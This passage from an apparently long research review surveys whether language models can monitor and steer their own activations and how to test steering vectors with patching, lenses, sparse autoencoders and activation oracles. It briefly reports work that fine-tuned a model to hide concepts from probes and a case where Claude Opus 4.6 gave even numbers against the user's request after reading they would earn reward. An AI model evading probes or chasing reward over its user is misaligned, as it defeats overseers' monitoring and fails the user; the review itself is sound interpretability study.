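Most models could also adjust how strongly they represented a concept. Kowalski and colleagues asked them to think about a concept "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, and in Llama 3.1 8B the projections followed the requested order almost perfectly. Models controlled timing less exactly, and were better at concentrating a concept near the end of a sentence than at the beginning or in the middle. None could confine it to a particular layer.

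The effect was strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have spare capacity because the model needs less information there to copy the sentence. However, the effect persisted in a harder task, in which Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials with an instruction to think about a concept. The concept's representation stayed elevated on all but the hardest problems, where the result was uncertain. The model's accuracy was the same as without the instruction.

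Control did not increase with model size. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score, and within most model families the newer models scored lower.

A model can apparently also do a small calculation while copying text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Its representations were read with a variant of the logit lens that corrects for the average effect of later layers. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The same study found that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. But these numbers can't be just traces of words in the prompt, because the model had to compute both.

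### Learning from scores

All of these instructions name the concept or the calculation. In-context neurofeedback instead uses examples to show the model what to control. It is based on experiments in which people watch a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* adapts the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using sentences about moral and immoral behaviour:

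1. Choose a direction in the activations at one layer.
2. Run the model on a sentence, average its activations over the tokens, and take the dot product with the direction.
3. Convert this score into a label, 1 for high or 0 for low.
4. Show the model many sentences with their labels, as earlier turns in a conversation.
5. Give the model a new sentence to label (reporting), ask it to write a sentence that matches a given label (explicit control), or ask it to match the label while a sentence chosen by the researchers is filled in as its reply (implicit control).

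The researchers took one direction from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. They compared it with principal components of the activations, ranked by how much of the variation each explains.

Llama 3.1 8B's reporting improved with more examples. The model learned the labels from the moral direction fastest and did better on the leading principal components than on later ones, but it performed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve.

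Explicit control followed a similar pattern. It was strongest for the moral direction and generally stronger for leading components than for later ones. Implicit control was much weaker and close to zero in early layers. Both kinds tended to be stronger in deeper layers and larger models. The researchers conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activation space.

Even within that part, control was imprecise. Prompts aimed at other directions usually moved a leading component further than prompts aimed at that component. We would not expect this if the model had found the target direction and was adjusting it specifically.

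### Could the model just be copying a pattern?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can produce these results without any access to its own activations. Suppose the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about harming them. A model asked to match label 1 can continue the pattern by writing another sentence about helping people, and the probe's score then rises because of the sentence's content.

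Singh and colleagues had already found evidence for this in the reporting task. They trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. For the first principal component, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B did from the same number of examples. They also shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which gave a direction unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This shows that the original accuracy could have come from the text alone. It doesn't prove that the model has no access to its activations, because an arbitrary direction may be harder to report.

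A more complicated reporting task has the same problem. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a false answer. They measured how strongly each competing answer, such as Paris or New York, was present in the activations while the model reasoned. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted whether this strength was low, medium or high with 42% to 54% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Singh and colleagues reached 48% to 57% with classifiers that saw only the embeddings of two names.

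Two other results are harder to explain by the text alone. When the two models' measurements differed, each model predicted its own better than the other's. In Gemma, injecting an activation that encoded the false answer raised the share of "high" predictions for that answer from 17% to 47%, although the text was unchanged. This suggests that the reports depend on the activations, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would require looking more closely inside the network.

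The objection also applies to implicit control, even though the sentence is fixed. The examples may lead the model to prepare a kind sentence, and traces of that preparation could remain in its activations when the researchers fill in a different one. Lindsey makes the same point and acknowledges a similar weakness in the "aquariums" experiment, where the instruction to write nothing else was meant to reduce that weakness. The second bracket in the equation above would still not be zero, because the activations would have changed while the text stayed the same, but the change would be a by-product of preparing to write something.

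### Hiding the target

To rule out this explanation, Aoki and colleagues designed a test that requires privileged access to the model's activations. They removed the labelled examples, told the model to output the same sentence at every turn, and asked it to maximise a score without explaining how they computed it. Someone who sees only the conversation can't work out what the score measures, but the model could in principle, because the information is in its activations.

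The score came from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. If the probe gave a 70% probability that a sentence was positive, the score was 70. In a second condition, the score was reversed, so the same sentence scored 30 and the model had to lower the probe's probability to do well. In a third, the scores were random. Each session lasted 50 turns.

For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's reading rose in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded a lower reading, so some of the change was not due to control. For example, if the reading rose from 50 to 70 when the score rewarded positivity and from 50 to 68 when it rewarded negativity, only the 2-point difference would depend on the reward.

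Aoki and colleagues compared the final turns in this way for four Llama and Qwen3 models, three datasets and five layers. They tested both the probe's reading and the model's own judgement of the sentence, for a total of 120 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of them, but it was always small (less than half a standard deviation for the probe). Qwen3 8B accounted for 19 of the 45 and the larger Qwen3 32B for only 6. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models don't reliably control their activations under these conditions.

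This doesn't contradict the experiments with named concepts. To succeed here, a model has to work out from a series of numbers alone which internal change raises the score, and then repeat that change. A model might be able to strengthen "aquariums" on request and still fail to find that change. Aoki and colleagues say that success on their test would demonstrate privileged control, but failure doesn't rule it out.

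### Letting one model write for another

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tests free writing and fixed sentences separately. In the free-writing experiment, a writer model produces sentences and a subject model reads them. Over 20 turns, the writer tries to raise or lower a score computed from the subject's activations. If access to its own activations helps a model, it should move its own score further than another, equally good writer could.

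The researchers used 42 scores, most chosen to have no obvious connection to a sentence's meaning. One kind measures how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They rescaled each score so that 100 points covers nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences. They then subtracted the change seen in sessions with random scores from the measured change.

Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. The other three models stayed within a point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. To make the comparison exact, the researchers fitted

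effect of writer W on subject S ≈ m + a_W + b_S

to the pairs of different models. Here m is the average effect, a_W is how much better than average the writer is, and b_S is how much more easily than average the subject's scores move. Suppose m is 6, a model's a is 10 and its b is 2. The formula predicts that it will move its own score by 18 points, so a result of 25 would suggest that access to its own activations had helped. No model did significantly better than its prediction.

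A model might instead change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. This would raise b_S and so would not show up in the comparison. But when the weaker writers Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 3.1 32B wrote the sentences, Gemma's and Qwen's scores did not change. Gemma and Qwen were still reading the same kind of instructions and feedback, so a strong ability to change their own processing should have shown up in their scores. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that pattern matching explains at least part of the success in free writing.

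The researchers then filled in the same sentence as the model's reply at each of 30 turns, so the model generated no text. They compared sessions that asked for a higher score with sessions that asked for a lower one, again after subtracting the results with random scores. By the last turn, the gap had reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5 27B, 1.1 points in Qwen3.6 27B and 0.4 points in Gemma 4 31B. All three gaps were statistically significant, while those in the other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

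Gemma had moved its scores the most in free writing, but here its effect was the smallest of the three models. At the last turn, Gemma showed an effect only when the prompt explained how the score was computed. The explanation made no difference for the two Qwen models, whose effects appeared within a few turns and persisted.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can use feedback to change its activations while the text stays fixed, although the change is less than 2% of the normal range. Some doubt remains because real scores are related from one turn to the next and random ones are not. Any effect of this difference cancels out if it is the same whether the model is trying to raise or lower the score, but Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores act differently in the two cases. They also don't know how the numbers in the conversation influence the activations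 on the sentence.

### Could reinforcement learning train this ability?

Nobody seems to have used reinforcement learning to train a model to control its activations on request, though the literature search for this report was limited. As far as Kowalski and colleagues know, none of their 25 models was trained to do this. The ability seems to develop during ordinary training. In two OLMo models, the overall control score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 in the finished base models. It reached 0.40 and 0.42 after further training.

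Other kinds of training have come close. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect added vectors, and Kowalski and colleagues expect that similar training could greatly improve control. Baldelli and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned a model to hide harmless concepts from probes, an ability that carried over to probes it had not seen in training.

Reinforcement learning works poorly when the model has to copy a fixed sentence. If the reward is the projection onto "aquariums", and the model gets it only by copying the sentence exactly, then every successful answer to a given prompt has the same tokens, and therefore the same activations and the same reward. The policy gradient can teach the model to copy the sentence, but it can't favour one successful copy over another. Backpropagating through the activations would avoid this problem.

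Letting the model write reasoning before the sentence would also make the rewards differ, because different reasoning would lead to different activations. But the model might then learn to control its activations through the text again, by choosing which words to write beforehand.

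## Which interpretability methods can tell the explanations apart?

Suppose a researcher has a vector that makes a 32-layer model refuse harmless requests. The vector works well when added after layer 15 but does nothing when added after layer 20 at the same strength. At least five explanations would fit this result, and testing each one requires a different experiment.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
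|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The output barely responds to small rotations at layer 20, then changes sharply | Rotate the activation by increasing angles |
| Too little change of angle | The vector works at layer 20 if it turns the activation as far as it did at layer 15 | Match the angles at the two layers |
| No downstream route | Layers 16 to 20 did something essential that no fixed vector added later can replace | Insert what those layers wrote when the vector was at layer 15 |
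| Active recovery | The vector has an effect at first, but later layers or later sentences undo it | Follow the change from layer to layer, and score the start of the answer separately |
| The vector does not encode the concept at layer 20 | A different vector of the same length works there | Recompute the vector from layer-20 activations |

A plateau or active recovery is less likely here because fewer layers follow layer 20 than layer 15. Plateaus build up over the layers after a perturbation, and active recovery depends on those layers compensating for it. Either could still contribute, for instance if the perturbation at layer 20 is smaller relative to the activation.

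The researcher should also check that the vector changes the text as well as the scores at layer 20, for instance by measuring the logit of "I" (as in "I cannot") minus the logit of "Here" after the same prompt.

### Changing the angle

The easiest test is to adjust the steering strength so that the vector turns the activations by the same angle at different layers. Suppose the vector has length 20 and is at right angles to the activations, which have length 40 at layer 15 and 100 at layer 20. At strength 1, it turns the activations by 27 degrees at layer 15 but by only 11 degrees at layer 20. A strength of 2.5 at layer 20 would also give 27 degrees, and a strength of 0.4 at layer 15 would give 11. If the effect appears at layer 20 with strength 2.5 and disappears at layer 15 with strength 0.4, the angle is enough to explain the original result.

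A sweep through many angles can show whether there is also a plateau. If there is, the logit difference stays nearly flat at small angles and then jumps; otherwise, it should start to change at the smallest angles. Sweeps can mislead if the researcher measures KL divergence, which looks flat at small angles whether or not there is a plateau. They can also mislead if the researcher adds more of the vector instead of rotating the activation, because this changes the activation's length as well.

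A Jacobian gives the slope of this curve at zero angle for every direction at once, so it is useful for finding sensitive directions. But the slope is close to zero both inside a plateau and when no later component uses the vector, so a researcher can't distinguish the two cases from a low value alone.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that a linear map can reproduce a model's output on a given input almost exactly. The map holds the nonlinear parts of the network at the values they had for that input. A steering vector changes those values, so a near-perfect fit is poor evidence of how the model will respond to strong steering.

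### Patching what the layers wrote

To test for a missing route, the researcher can start from the run steered at layer 15. By layer 20, its residual stream differs from the unsteered one by αv + U, where U is everything that layers 16 to 20 wrote differently because of the vector. Activation patching can insert either part into an unsteered run on the same text, at every token. The results might look like this:

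| Inserted after layer 20 | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| αv | 0.5 |
| U | 8 |
| αv + U | 10 |

The last row must equal the effect of steering at layer 15, because everything after layer 20 depends only on the residual stream at that point. The other two rows don't have to add up to it, because the later layers are nonlinear. Here, most of the effect depends on what layers 16 to 20 added to the stream.

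The researcher can then average U over many prompts and add the average as a fixed vector on new prompts. If this works, steering is still possible at layer 20, and the original vector was the wrong one for that layer. If only each prompt's own U works, layers 16 to 20 probably did something that depends on the prompt. Even if the average fails, a trained vector might work, as happened in the image generators.

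To test for active recovery, a researcher can look for later components whose outputs oppose the vector and freeze them at their unsteered outputs. If refusals appear, those components were cancelling the vector. Freezing all the later layers would not be a fair test, because the vector could then affect the scores only directly.

### When patching one direction misleads

Patching is riskier when researchers replace only one direction of an activation, especially a direction they have trained to have a large effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and

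output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect, and unit 2 could have an effect but is always zero.

If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation for x = 5 along the diagonal between units 1 and 2, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch has turned on a pathway that the network never uses, so the diagonal only looks like the direction that carries x.

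They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary". They trained a direction inside one MLP to change which name the model ranks higher. Patching that direction reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, whereas patching all of the MLP's hidden activations slightly increased the lead. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero shrank the reduction to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same check, reducing the lead by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

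In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, patching along unit 3 correctly gives 5, but patching without the part of that direction that the output weights ignore gives only 1.8. They also point out that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases. The objection shows that failing the check does not prove a direction is spurious, but it doesn't explain why one direction of an MLP should have a large effect when the whole MLP has none.

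In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn that comparison into a general test. They prove that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part has more effect than the whole, the rest must have the opposite effect. In one example, patching the whole activation at a verb in a film review produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching one trained direction produced 86%. If these effects add up, the rest of the activation contributed about −77%.

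Across six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Freezing the attention patterns removed 58% of the total excess effect but only about 10% of the whole activations' effect. The excess came largely from the training objective, which rewarded ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, the two effects were close.

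Difference-in-means directions, which require no training, also stayed close to it on most tasks. Steering vectors trained for a large effect, such as those from MELBO, are therefore probably more prone to this problem than difference-in-means vectors. But these experiments only swapped values between real activations, so a difference-in-means vector added at high strength could still activate unusual pathways.

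### Reading the vector's content

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information the same way the last one does, so a meaningless list of tokens at layer 15 or 20 is not good evidence that the vector lacks the concept.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer, the researchers computed the Jacobian from that layer to the last one, including effects on later tokens, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by this average before applying the unembedding shows which words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers found the Jacobian lens more reliable than the logit lens in earlier layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the final output from each layer, often missed intermediate steps of the computation.

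They also used the lens to find out which part of a concept vector a model can report. They split each vector into a combination of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They replaced the chosen concept with another, using only one part of the vectors at a time and scaling both parts to the same size. The new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the lens part and 5% with the remainder.

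Even that 5% depended on the lens directions. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers held the activations at their normal values along those directions throughout the network. The same method could test whether the refusal vector acts through a suspected route.

Most of the vector thus had little influence on what the model reported, so a vector at layer 20 could encode a concept mostly in directions that barely affect the answer. However, the lens covers only single-token concepts, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the lens's directions are only meant to approximate the space in which the model works. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

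Probes can find information that the model never uses. They can also mislead in steering experiments, because adding a difference-in-means vector always raises the reading of a probe that points in the same direction, even if the vector is useless. A better test is to train the probe on other texts and apply it several layers after the one where the vector is added.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used a probe that predicted how Llama 3.3 70B would respond, before it wrote anything, with 87% accuracy, and then intervened on the probe's direction. Adding the direction raised the rate of one kind of response from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length had no effect. These results are much better evidence that the direction influences the response than the probe's accuracy alone.

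### Why sparse autoencoders misdescribe steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder could in principle show which features make up a steering vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) tested this on a corrigibility vector from Gemma 2 2B, using a vector of zeros, which contains no features, as a control. The results were nearly the same. The most active feature scored 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and the second most active scored 36.3 and 35.9.

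The autoencoder was trained on ordinary activations, which are much longer than steering vectors and share a large constant component. It adds a fixed offset to each feature to compensate for that component. For one feature, ordinary activations contribute about −86 and the offset is +86, so the feature normally stays near zero. The steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so it lacks the shared component, and the offset alone activates the feature. Making the vector longer does not restore the component.

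A steering vector also has to weaken some features, but the autoencoder can represent only positive amounts of a feature. Of the features active on either kind of training prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The autoencoder can omit these features or, worse, activate an unrelated one that points in roughly the opposite direction.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activations for each prompt in a pair separately, then subtracting one result from the other. This keeps the autoencoder's inputs normal and allows features to have negative amounts, but it doubles the opportunities for error, and they had not yet tested it. The researcher with the refusal vector could use the same approach to compare the features in steered and unsteered activations, though strong steering may still move the activations outside the range the autoencoder was trained on.

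### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models match or beat earlier interpretability methods on tests of finding a model's hidden properties. However, it is hard to know where an oracle's answers come from.

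*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared similar tools with a model that received only the original text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the best tool and the text-only model both averaged 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Ministral 8B, the best tool averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. When the describing model knew facts that the model it was describing did not, it often supplied its own knowledge. A correct description may therefore contain nothing about the described model's internal processing.

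Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on questions about what a model was going to write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. With this and other changes, a combined score adjusted for guessing rose from 0.24 to 0.44, but the oracles still frequently invented details. On a task of guessing a secret word, single answers were 46.6% accurate. When the oracle was asked the same question ten times and at least eight answers agreed, accuracy was 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items reached that level of agreement.

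Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They rewarded the first model more when the reconstruction was closer. The descriptions still contained many false details, and this did not improve with training. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

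Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a causal test of the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had read that even numbers would earn it a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

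A steering experiment avoids part of the problem with these tools. If a researcher compares descriptions of steered and unsteered activations from the same text, a consistent difference must come from the vector. But the describer is a language model too, and a "coffee" vector may steer it into writing about coffee. Its description would then be weak evidence about whether the original model uses the vector at layer 20. Natural language autoencoders also rescale every activation to length 1, so they can't detect a change in length alone.

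### Controls

None of these methods makes up for a missing control. The table shows what each of the main ones rules out.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Any push of that size would have the same effect |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | Any direction along which real activations vary would have the same effect |
| The same fixed text for both runs | The effect comes from words the model has already written |
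| Several strengths | The chosen strength was too weak or too strong to show the effect |
| Held-out prompts | The vector works only on the prompts used to build it |

Random directions are the easiest of these controls to pass, because networks often respond less to them than to differences between real activations. A stricter control uses the difference between two randomly paired activations, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did in their plateau experiments. If such a vector also causes refusals, the effect isn't specific to refusal.

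Fixed text isolates the vector's effect at each token, but it can hide a behaviour that builds up over several sentences, or a recovery from it, so researchers also need to let the model write freely.

Trying several strengths matters most when the result is negative, because failure at several strengths is much better evidence than failure at one. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, the remainder of each concept vector rarely produced a report even at several times the strength that worked for the lens part.

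Held-out prompts matter most for trained vectors. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a separate vector for every layer and token position in GPT-2 models, which can mean about 1.46 million trained numbers for a 19-token prompt in the largest model. The vectors worked well on the training prompts but often much less well on new ones. They also pointed in different directions each time the researchers repeated the training, so interpreting the direction from a single run would have been a mistake.
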